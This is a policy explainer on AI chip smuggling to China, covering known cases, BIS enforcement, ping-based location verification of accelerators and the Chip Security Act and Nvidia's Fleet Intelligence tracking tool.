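Within two weeks of the first Super Micro case, prosecutors indicted three people on charges of conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia responded in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that its checks worked well and that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us". This may well be true, but most buyers get Nvidia's chips from server makers and resellers, so a refusal from Nvidia may not stop them.

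### Why smugglers move whole servers

These cases mostly involve complete servers because an accelerator is of little use on its own. The usual version of the H100 is a module that bolts onto a board with seven others and depends on the server for power and cooling. Nvidia also sells the H100 as a card that fits many ordinary servers and is easier to move individually, but anyone training a large model will prefer the eight-chip servers for their faster links between chips.

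Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Ten thousand of these servers would weigh 1,300 tonnes and need around 100 megawatts. A GB300 rack weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling, which many older data centres lack.

Matching the total processing performance (TPP) of 82,000 H100s would take about 190,000 RTX 5090s. The cards would use slightly more electricity than the H100 servers, but buyers could spread them across thousands of homes and small workshops.

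Large clusters also need more support than gaming cards, which people can usually run for years without contacting the manufacturer. Among thousands of accelerators, some fail every week, and the owner needs spare parts, new firmware and technicians who know the equipment. A support request to Nvidia or the server maker normally includes a serial number, which the company can check against its sales records. The owner of a diverted cluster has to do without this help or rely on independent repair shops like the ones GamersNexus found in Asia.

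This advantage has limits. A smuggler can sell the servers one by one, and a single server draws only about as much power as a few electric kettles. Even a large cluster is hard to identify in China, which has many legitimate data centres that US officials cannot inspect. A satellite image of a data centre can't show whether the chips inside came from Huawei or Nvidia.

It may be easier to notice that a cluster is missing from where it should be. If a customer takes delivery of 6,500 eight-chip servers for a site in Malaysia, the servers should draw up to about 66 megawatts once they are working. If the site's electricity meter still shows only a small fraction of that six months later, either the project is badly delayed or the servers are somewhere else. This check would not work for a gaming card, because its buyer never has to say where or how often it will run.

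### How many chips have smugglers diverted?

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for CSET, Tavenner (2026) cites an unattributed estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about two-thirds of the number of H100s and H200s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in a single quarter of 2024. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000.

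CNAS and Epoch AI have both built statistical models of smuggling from the known cases. Indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten schemes, which give a minimum. To get from there to a total, researchers have to judge how much smuggling nobody has discovered. In simplified form:

total smuggled chips = chips in known cases ÷ share of smuggling that has come to light

CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, whom Tavenner interviewed, considers two possibilities, that 50% of smuggling is still hidden or that 90% is. No one has good evidence for choosing between them. If the known cases involved 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 under the first possibility and a million under the second.

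Even the number of chips in known cases is uncertain. Indictments often give values in dollars rather than numbers of chips, most accusations have not yet reached a verdict, and two reports may describe the same servers. The figure of 450,000 is plausible, since the Super Micro case alone might account for almost a fifth of it, but it is too uncertain to show more than that smuggling is a large business.

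### BIS and the whistleblower bill

BIS looks for diversion through trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips, voluntary disclosures by companies, and visits to buyers abroad. It had fewer than 600 employees in 2024, and they also wrote the rules and handled licences for everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. As recently as 2025, one export control officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. BIS normally carries out a little over a thousand overseas checks a year, for all types of goods.

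BIS can check an entire data centre in a single visit, so it would not have to visit servers one at a time. That would be impractical for 450,000 accelerators, which would fill about 56,000 eight-chip servers. The 70,000 accelerators in Megaspeed's largest orders would probably have occupied only a handful of sites, and a small team could have inspected them all in a month. It is much harder for BIS to check the many small resellers who handle a few dozen servers each, and it could check very few of the people who buy gaming cards.

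The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay people inside these businesses to come forward. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced it in April 2025. It passed the Senate unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A whistleblower whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. BIS would have to set up a secure way to submit reports, open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The bill also promises whistleblowers confidentiality and protection against retaliation.

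The House has to approve the whistleblower bill before it can become law. In December 2026 House leaders put three export control bills, including the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, into the final version of the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) does not list the whistleblower bill among the three.

The case for the bill is good, because employees often know things an inspector would take months to find out. A warehouse worker may know that servers left the day after they arrived, and Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts about orders while the company could still refuse them. The programme would also cost taxpayers little, since fines would pay for the rewards and the running costs.

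But BIS would still need investigators to follow up the tips within the deadline, and the fund would have little money until the first fines came in. The rewards also depend on how much the government collects. An employee who reports a large American server maker could become rich, while someone who exposes a small trading company in Shenzhen with no assets abroad might get nothing.

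## Ping-based location checks on AI chips

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the defendants showed inspectors non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, after the real machines had gone to China (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). A dummy server can carry a copied sticker, but it contains no chip that can sign a message with the right cryptographic key. Ping-based location verification uses such a signature, together with the time a message takes to travel, to check that a particular chip is near a known place.

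The technique is older than the AI chip controls. Researchers developed most versions of it to check whether cloud companies kept customers' data in the promised country. Brass and Aarne proposed it for AI chips in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* in April 2024.

### How the check works

A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to see how quickly it answers. In a location check, the pings come from trusted servers in known places, which researchers call landmarks. The basic exchange has five steps:

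1. A landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it holds.
3. The signed answer travels back to the landmark, which stops the timer.
4. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip that answered.
5. It converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signing in step 2 is a form of attestation, which recent data-centre chips already offer so that customers can check what hardware they are renting.

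Most accelerators cannot run this exchange over the internet by themselves. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical outline with no named author and the same title as Brass and Aarne's report, proposes that the server's ordinary processor relay the messages. That processor must not be able to copy the accelerator's key, or it could answer for a chip that was somewhere else.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The signal has to go out and come back, so:

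maximum distance = (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2) × 200 km

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

Replies always take longer than the straight-line distance requires, because cables follow coasts and roads, network equipment holds messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign the reply. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the calculated maximum distance. A chip 300 km away might therefore get a maximum of 1,000 km, but delay can't make a chip 3,000 km away appear to be within 1,000 km.

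The outline suggests that each landmark send about 20 pings and keep the fastest time, to reduce the effect of brief congestion. This doesn't help if every message takes a long route. Brass and Aarne give the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km between cities 7,500 km apart. They also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. The formula converts 356 milliseconds into a maximum distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so that limit doesn't rule out any location.

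### Telling one country from another

Brass and Aarne worked through two cases with real network timings, using a landmark in Osaka. In both, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip. In the first case it installs the chip in Tokyo, and in the second it resells the chip to a restricted company in Shanghai.

| Where the chip is | One-way time to Osaka | Maximum distance | Could it be in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
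| Tokyo | 4.665 milliseconds | 933 km | no |
| Shanghai | 24.24 milliseconds | 4,848 km | yes |

The nearest part of China is about 1,000 km from Osaka, so the first result shows that the chip is not in China. The second result is a reason to ask the owner about the chip, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in China, because a circle of 4,848 km around Osaka also includes all of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

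A landmark can clear a chip only if the calculated limit is shorter than the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted territory. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that answers a Singapore landmark within 19 milliseconds is not in China. That leaves ample time for network delay at a data centre in southern Malaysia. The Taiwan Strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest point. A chip would have to answer a landmark on the Taiwanese coast there within 1.3 milliseconds, and the delay from a slightly indirect cable could push the response past that limit.

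A second landmark narrows the area because the chip has to be inside both circles. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur answers a Singapore landmark in 7 milliseconds, so it is no more than 700 km away. This rules out China, but the chip could still be in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia. If it also answers a landmark in Penang, in north-west Malaysia, within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 400 km from there. Singapore is about 600 km from Penang, so the chip isn't in Singapore. It could still be in part of Sumatra, in Indonesia, and ruling that out would take a third landmark.

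Researchers can locate a chip more precisely by estimating distance from typical network speeds instead of the speed of light. The landmarks ping each other, and researchers compare the times with the known distances between landmarks and fit a curve that about 95% of the measurements stay under. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how software can then search for the location that best fits the distance estimates from all the landmarks. One experiment reportedly located ordinary computers, not AI chips, to within about 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and another did so with similar precision in the United States using 450.

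Estimates based on typical network speeds are more precise than the limit set by the speed of light, but an unusually fast connection can make a chip look closer than it is. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that attackers can add delay but cannot remove it. That is true of the speed-of-light limit, but not of these estimates.

The figure of 200 km per millisecond assumes that the whole route is fibre. Radio travels at about 300 km per millisecond, so the most cautious version of the check uses that speed. This raises the limit for the Tokyo chip to about 1,400 km, which reaches Shanghai. Brass and Aarne tried this version with real timings and thought it might fail more than half the time to clear chips that were in their declared locations.

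### From the 2024 proposal to the H100

Brass and Aarne separated the hard problem of finding an unknown chip anywhere in the world, several parts of which they left open, from the much easier one of showing that a chip is outside a restricted country. The second is easier because the owner has already said where the chip is, and the landmark only needs to rule out restricted countries. They thought software alone could do this on existing accelerators, with at most several dozen landmarks, and that setting up the system and running it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million.

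Avellar and Grunewald's later estimate is higher, putting the cost of the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus up to $1 million for developing the chip's firmware. Spread over a million accelerators, even $12.5 million a year is only $12.50 a chip, or 0.05% of the price of an H100.

Other researchers took up the idea in 2025. CNAS (2025) recommended that chip designers add software that would let an owner prove that a chip was not in China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the method highly feasible on a timescale of two to four years, but relatively imprecise.

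By the end of 2025, a prototype using the signing and timing method described above was working on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call it a "rudimentary version" of the approach. It showed that a chip already on the market could take part without new hardware. Nvidia has since built an optional tool on the same principle, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The prototype is weaker evidence about accuracy. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for a law on location checks, says that ping-based checks can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km) and mentions the H100 prototypes, but it gives no test results for them. Dorsey claims only that the method can identify the country. Judging by the European experiment, 50 miles is plausible where landmarks are close together, but that accuracy shouldn't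 be expected everywhere.

### Comparison with GPS, inspections and inventory tools

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in October 2026, is the fullest comparison of the alternatives. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they reviewed five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation covers GPS, methods based on nearby networks, and pings.

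| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | inspectors visit and check serial numbers | slow and expensive; stickers can be false |
| Mail-in inspection | the owner sends in chips that an inspector picks at random | someone has to be able to recognise a substitute |
| Video inspection | staff or fixed cameras show the machines | the owner may control what the camera sees |
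| Inventory tools | software lists the chips in a data centre | the list comes from the owner's own systems |
| GPS | the chip works out its position from satellites, to within 3 to 100 metres | signals are easy to imitate and often don't get indoors |
| Nearby networks | the chip reports phone masts, wifi or internet addresses, often accurate to 50 to 500 metres | usually needs an antenna; relies on insecure public systems |
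| Pings | landmarks time the chip's signed answers, to within 10 to 1,000 km | imprecise; works only while the chip is connected |

According to Brass and Aarne, GPS is thousands of times more precise than pings under good conditions. But GPS was designed to help people who want to know where they are, and an export control check also has to work when the chip's owner would prefer it to fail.

The CSET researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They found that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four criteria. None of the other methods was secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. The researchers recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, so that a company could choose inspections if it did not want new software on its chips.

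Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic about mail-in inspections, which they rate as highly effective. An inspector would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Removing chips should not disrupt a data centre much. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s found that the operator already replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. But Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner could put the right serial number on a different chip, so CSET's doubts about security seem reasonable unless the embassy also switches the chip on and checks its signature.

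To compare the two methods that passed, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each one they estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect:

cost-effectiveness = diverted chips detected ÷ cost

Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This makes sense because a landmark costs about the same whether it checks a thousand chips or a hundred thousand, and it can check them again the next day for almost nothing. Inspectors have to travel to each site, and a visit only shows what was there that day.

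The number of scenarios makes the result sound more certain than it is. The simulation tries many combinations of assumptions about things like prices and smuggling rates, but nobody has yet run a ping-based system on a national scale to check them. If all the scenarios shared a mistaken assumption, running more of them would not reveal it. Still, it would be very surprising if inspections were the cheaper option, since they were more expensive in the simulation across the whole range that the researchers thought worth testing.

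Feldgoise also told Tavenner that ping-based checks have "serious limitations that reduce [their] usefulness". He expects them to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but says it is impossible to know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections. Avellar and Grunewald similarly recommend regular pings as a first check, followed by a video call or a visit when something looks wrong.

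### Can anyone trust the key?

The method depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone could copy the key out of an H100, a different machine in Malaysia could answer the pings while the H100 worked in China. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design this security system to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip.

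This objection is serious because a smuggler has the chip in hand. But the key is inside the silicon, and extracting it takes highly specialised tools, according to James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Each chip also has its own key, so a group that diverted 10,000 eight-chip servers would have to extract about 80,000 keys, and would probably ruin some expensive chips. A government might think that worthwhile for a few important machines, but it would be a poor method for smuggling chips in bulk.

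Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a key. Their test makes different parts of the chip race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies slightly from chip to chip, so the results form a kind of fingerprint. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many different starting numbers before selling the chip. A landmark would later pick one of those numbers, and the chip would rerun the race from it.

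A test of this method on 24 rented H200s used two starting numbers, with ten runs of each per chip, or 480 runs in total. With eight of every ten runs as the record, a single new run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. The better match from two new runs identified the right chip every time.

This is a promising result from a very small test. Telling 24 chips apart is much easier than telling a million apart, and Tee and Happel have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as chips age, travel or heat up. Timing is also a problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. A 1% variation is 29 milliseconds, which the distance formula converts to 2,900 km. The race would have to become much shorter or extremely regular before landmark measurements based on it could distinguish Malaysia from China.

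A well-funded adversary could also try to interfere with the timings or the landmarks. Brass and Aarne compare the method to a spam filter, which misses some skilful attempts but is still useful because it stops most careless ones.

### Chips that don't answer

A chip can't respond to a ping while it is still in its box, so the method reveals very little between export and installation, as Avellar and Grunewald note. Prosecutors say the Super Micro servers disappeared during this period. Smugglers could also keep chips offline after installing them, as some legitimate data centres do for security.

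The lack of an answer can still be useful if somebody expects one, because it can suggest that a cluster is missing. If only 500 of 20,000 accelerators have reported six months after delivery, the exporter has good reason to ask about the rest. An inspector could then visit and ask to see the chips sign a message on the spot, which a dummy server could not do.

Ping-based checks only work if someone has a list of the chips and the dates by which they should report. The outline suggests that owners should also report when they sell a chip or take it out of use, since it would otherwise seem to be missing. Isolated data centres would need inspections instead of pings. That exception is reasonable if there are few such sites, but it would become a loophole if any buyer could claim to run one.

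### False alarms and missing landmarks

Chips that are where their owners say they are will sometimes fail the check. *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*, a post that tried out Brass and Aarne's method, identified frequent false alarms as a possible problem and suggested a fix. The number of false alarms grows with the number of chips. If landmarks checked a million such chips every day and 1% failed, there would be 10,000 false alarms a day, far more than BIS could investigate.

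Repeating the check helps a lot when the cause of a failure is temporary. If failures were independent, only one chip in a million would fail three times in a row, cutting the 10,000 alarms to about one. In practice a bad network route can last for weeks, so the improvement would be smaller. The outline recommends comparing results over hours or days and reporting a chip only if its results stay suspicious. Investigators could then check the route the messages took or ask the internet provider before accusing anyone.

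False alarms at data centres also come in groups. If a damaged cable slows the connection to a building with 20,000 accelerators, all of them may fail the check at once, but the operator could explain every failure in a single phone call.

The other way to reduce false alarms is to put landmarks closer to the chips. Brass and Aarne thought that a few landmarks would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and western Europe, because those regions are far from China and other restricted countries. East Asia, parts of South-East Asia and eastern Europe might need one for each large city. Gdansk in Poland, for example, is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Berlin would be no use there.

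Adding landmarks doesn't always help. In countries with less developed networks, a message between two local cities may travel through another country, so even a landmark 50 km from the chip can get a very slow answer. The outline advises placing landmarks in data centres with a direct connection to the chip owner's internet provider. This requires some cooperation from local companies, and the landmarks need regular testing because network routes change.

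### Location does not identify the user

The most important objection for policy is that even an accurate ping can't show who is using a chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* points out that a chip in Singapore could be providing cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

If the machines covered by Megaspeed's agreement with Alibaba's subsidiary Apex were running in Malaysia as planned, they would have passed every location check while a Chinese company used them. Supporters of location checks can fairly reply that a check doesn't have to solve every problem. Chips still in Malaysia are within reach of a court order or a rule change, and their operator can cut off a customer, whereas Washington has no such options for servers in Shenzhen.

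Pings also reveal less than some critics fear. A ping gives the landmark the chip's identity and response time, but not the customer's data or what the chip is calculating. The location this reveals is hardly sensitive for a data-centre operator, because the building's address is usually public.

### Fixed racks, laptops and gaming PCs

Accelerators suit this method because of how data centres use them. An H100 normally stays in the same rack for years, runs day and night, and has a fast wired connection whose delay changes little from week to week. The company that owns it has staff who can install an update or answer a question. The expected location is also known, so the check can use the nearest landmark.

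Laptops have almost none of these advantages. They spend much of the day in sleep mode, and their owners take them abroad for ordinary reasons. Wifi and mobile networks can easily add 20 milliseconds to a round trip, which raises the distance limit by 2,000 km. Cho, Weinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*, note that locating computers by their response times can be very slow when there are many computers and the landmarks are far away. A system for laptops would have both problems, because there are many laptops and they could be anywhere.

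A gaming PC tends to stay in one house, but it may be switched off for a month while its owner is busy or on holiday. Home broadband is also slower and less predictable than a data centre's connection. The RTX 4090 lacks the attestation feature that the H100 uses to prove its identity, so a landmark server could time a reply but couldn't be sure which card had sent it. Nvidia could add the feature to later models, but that wouldn't help locate the tens of millions of cards already in use.

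False alarms would also be much harder to deal with. If a country required checks on 40 million gaming cards and only 0.1% failed each day, there would be 40,000 alarms a day, each from a different household. Officials would have to contact people one at a time, and most would turn out to have a bad connection or a new internet provider. The check would also reveal roughly where a private person is, which is more sensitive than the location of a data centre.

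Many people let a phone or laptop report its position so they can find it if they lose it. GPS is good enough for this because the owner wants the location to be right. An export check also has to work on the few owners who want to hide where their chips are. For gaming cards, those would include the workshops that rebuild RTX 5090s for Chinese servers. Nobody can tell at the factory which cards will end up in those workshops, so every card would need the feature.

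## Tracking duties on chip designers: the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Location checks will cover many chips only if chip designers supply the software and someone makes owners use it. Nvidia, the largest designer, writes the firmware and drivers for its chips, so it could add a check to most of the world's new accelerators with a software update.

By December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to show that AI chips had not gone to countries such as China. Nvidia had also announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

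### How the bill changed

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025. The House record lists eight sponsors, four from each party. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Exporters would have had to ship chips already "outfitted" with the mechanism, so inspecting a data centre would probably not have been enough.

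The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. In the committee's announcement, Huizenga credited technical assistance from the Trump administration and feedback from industry. In June he proposed adding a longer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the annual defence bill.

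| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted mechanisms | location verification on the chip | a choice that includes audits, attestations and pings | audits, attestations, pings, or others that the department approves |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | one year | one year, with proposed rules after 270 days |
| Information for BIS | licence holders must promptly report credible signs of diversion or tampering | companies in the supply chain must answer requests, even if they need no licence | BIS may require reports when a check fails, and may request records from the whole supply chain |

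The details of the March version come from the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) and Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

The options in the June text would suit different companies. Microsoft or Amazon could attest that it can account for every chip in its data centres abroad, as long as it keeps continuous control of the chips, including during repairs and disposal. A locally owned neocloud in Malaysia could do this only if the Commerce Department judged it reliable. Otherwise it would need audits or pings, or some other method that gave the department "significant confidence" that nobody had diverted the chips. The department could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

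Much of the work could therefore fall on operators and auditors, although the May 2025 bill had mainly required building something into the chip. This makes the requirement easier to meet, but it also makes superficial compliance easier. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, objects that the audits only have to be "periodic", which gives an owner time to prepare. The criticism is fair, since prosecutors say the defendants in the Super Micro case showed inspectors dummy servers. But a periodic audit can still be a surprise, and the Commerce Department could require short notice in its detailed rules.

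Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. If the stock of chips abroad is growing as fast as newly added capacity, about 2.5 times a year by Epoch AI's estimate, moving the deadline from 180 days to a year would make the stock of unchecked chips about 1.6 times as large when the requirement begins:

2.5^(185 ÷ 365) ≈ 1.6

The extra time is useful because the June text requires the department to consult companies and security experts, estimate costs and send Congress a report within 210 days. If the department wrote the rule in half that time, it might choose a check that produces thousands of false alarms.

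The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the committee version would require ten more BIS employees, costing an average of $240,000 each a year and about $12 million in total by 2031. It also expects very few additional people or companies to face penalties. Ten people could write the rules and read reports, but they couldn't investigate many suspicious data centres, so the law would depend heavily on companies doing the first checks properly.

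### The defence bill in December 2026

Chow reported that senators moved in July to add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill, along with two other export control measures, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Attaching the measures to the defence bill helps their chances because Congress passes one every year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers water projects, forests and the State Department, so a member who opposes chip tracking would have to vote against all of that to stop it.

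The House published this bill on 8 December, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated language the same day. According to The Business Times, support for the three measures grew after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in early December, when lawmakers pressed him on whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China.

None of this was law yet on 9 December. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill that day, and both chambers would then hold final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The Business Times expected Congress to pass the bill within days. Techkoll also reports concerns that Congress could tie the bill to a temporary budget measure, which might raise the risk of a government shutdown.

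Negotiators could have changed the June terms before December. In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) still described a choice between inspections, attestations and pings. If the June deadlines stayed the same and the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the department would have to propose rules by late September 2027 and put the requirement into effect by the end of 2027.

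### Why most consumer GPUs are exempt

The May 2025 bill used US export classification codes to define which chips it covered. The main code, 3A090, includes accelerators and any gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The bill would have covered the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, and could have required location verification on a card exported to a gamer in Germany. The RTX 5080 has a TPP of about 3,600, so it would have been exempt.

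The June text starts from similar codes but covers only products that their makers design or market for data centres. It also excludes ordinary central processors and chips that mainly direct network traffic. The Commerce Department would have to update the definition regularly to keep the requirement limited to data-centre products. No GeForce card would need a location check under these terms, however fast it was.

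This spares millions of gamers a check that would work poorly on their cards. But it repeats the weakness of the October 2023 export rule by making coverage depend on how Nvidia designs and sells a product. The L40S server card would need a mechanism, while the RTX 4090, which uses the same die, would not. A smuggler could still send RTX 5090s to a workshop that rebuilds them for servers, and the Act would not reveal where they went. The RTX PRO 5500, the workstation card that Chinese companies have ordered in the millions, would presumably also be exempt.

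The June text also exempts foundries that don't design the chips they make, and all chips inside the United States. The second exemption matters more for smuggling, because some of the chips in earlier criminal cases were shipped from the United States. An honest exporter would have to add a location check before shipping, but a trafficker who buys servers in Alabama and lies to customs will not.

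### Kill switches and geofencing

A kill switch lets someone shut down a chip remotely, and geofencing makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area. Either could do more against smuggling than a location check, which only alerts investigators that something may be wrong. A chip that stopped working in Shenzhen would be worth very little to a smuggler until somebody found a way around the restriction.

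The May 2025 bill required neither, but it ordered the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips and to check what chips were computing. If the department found such a method appropriate, it would have had to make exporters adopt it within two years. The June text drops both subjects and instead states that nothing in the section directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A similar clause covers location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

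This is weaker than a ban, because the clause limits only what this section orders the department to do, and another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. A later administration could try to require kill switches under older export law, although a court might well ask why Congress explicitly chose not to order them. Nvidia could also build a kill switch voluntarily, though it says it never would.

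Under the hardware clause, designers can comply with software or firmware, so they can start much earlier than if they had to wait for new chips. But they would have to rely on the keys in existing chips, which a well-equipped smuggler might be able to extract.

### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia's customers may worry about a kill switch even if they have not found one. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a system) in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them off remotely as mature.

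The timing was bad for Nvidia, which had learned only two weeks earlier that the US government would let it resume H20 sales. It replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly against building in any kill switches, because hackers could find and use them too. He cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while letting officials obtain the keys and listen in. A researcher soon found a way around the government's access, and hardly anyone wanted to buy the phones.

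Reber's argument is strong against kill switches, because a flaw in one could let an attacker shut down thousands of accelerators in hospitals, banks and laboratories at once. The argument is much less persuasive against a ping, which gives the landmark server no control over the chip. Customers also have to trust Nvidia already, because its firmware and drivers run on every card they buy. Anyone who fears that Washington could secretly order Nvidia to sabotage a chip has the same reason to fear an ordinary driver update.

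In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if political problems eased. It sold about $50 million worth, or 2.5% of the lower figure. The backdoor dispute was not the only cause, since the Chinese government also wanted its companies to buy Huawei's chips and may have welcomed a security reason for discouraging imports. Nobody has published evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor, and the bill that had alarmed the regulator was two months old and far from passing. Even so, the bill gave Beijing an argument against the H20.

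Nvidia has less to lose in China now, because its sales of data-centre chips there have fallen to almost nothing. Buyers in places such as the Gulf and South-East Asia matter more. Many of them may accept a check if they know exactly what it sends and to whom, especially if it makes chips easier to get. The June text encourages this, as it would have the department recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. Buyers would be much less likely to accept a kill switch, which is a good reason for the clause on kill switches even if it falls short of a ban.

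### What Nvidia reportedly told Bill Foster

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of an interview in *MIT Technology Review*.

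The account has limits because Foster wants the bill to pass, Nvidia's staff never put the statement in writing, and the company did not respond when journalists asked about it. But Foster is a physicist who designed chips before entering politics, so he is less likely than most members of Congress to have misunderstood a technical conversation. His account is also consistent with the prototype that was running on the H100 by the end of 2025.

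Both statements could be true of different things. Nvidia can make a chip respond to a ping, but nobody has yet run the checks on millions of chips in dozens of countries, with broken cables, isolated networks and owners who don't want to take part. Calling the whole system "untested" was therefore reasonable, but "potentially infeasible" was much harder to defend by March 2026, when the committee version of the bill let exporters use audits instead of pings.

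The trade group also represents smaller companies without a large software team or network of servers. These companies would need help to set up ping-based checks, though they could presumably share landmark servers. Nvidia had its own reason to leave the public argument to the trade group. If the largest designer had said openly that it could comply, lawmakers would have found it easier to impose the duty.

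### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia had by then built software with most of what a tracking duty would need. It announced the software in December 2025 as an optional tool for data-centre managers. An operator's servers run a small program that sends telemetry (automatic readings from the machines) to a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. The readings include power use, temperature, errors and how busy each chip is, so an operator can find an overheating rack or a group of idle accelerators. Nvidia said the software could read this information but could not change how a chip worked, and it published the program's code so that customers could check.

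On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which is free. The company's stated aim is "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool combines server telemetry with communication delays to assess whether chips are at their authorised locations.

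The two kinds of data are more useful together. A response time sets a limit on how far away a chip can be, while telemetry can show that 500 accelerators in one building stopped reporting on the same afternoon. That could mean a power cut or that someone is moving the chips, and either would give Nvidia a reason to call the operator.

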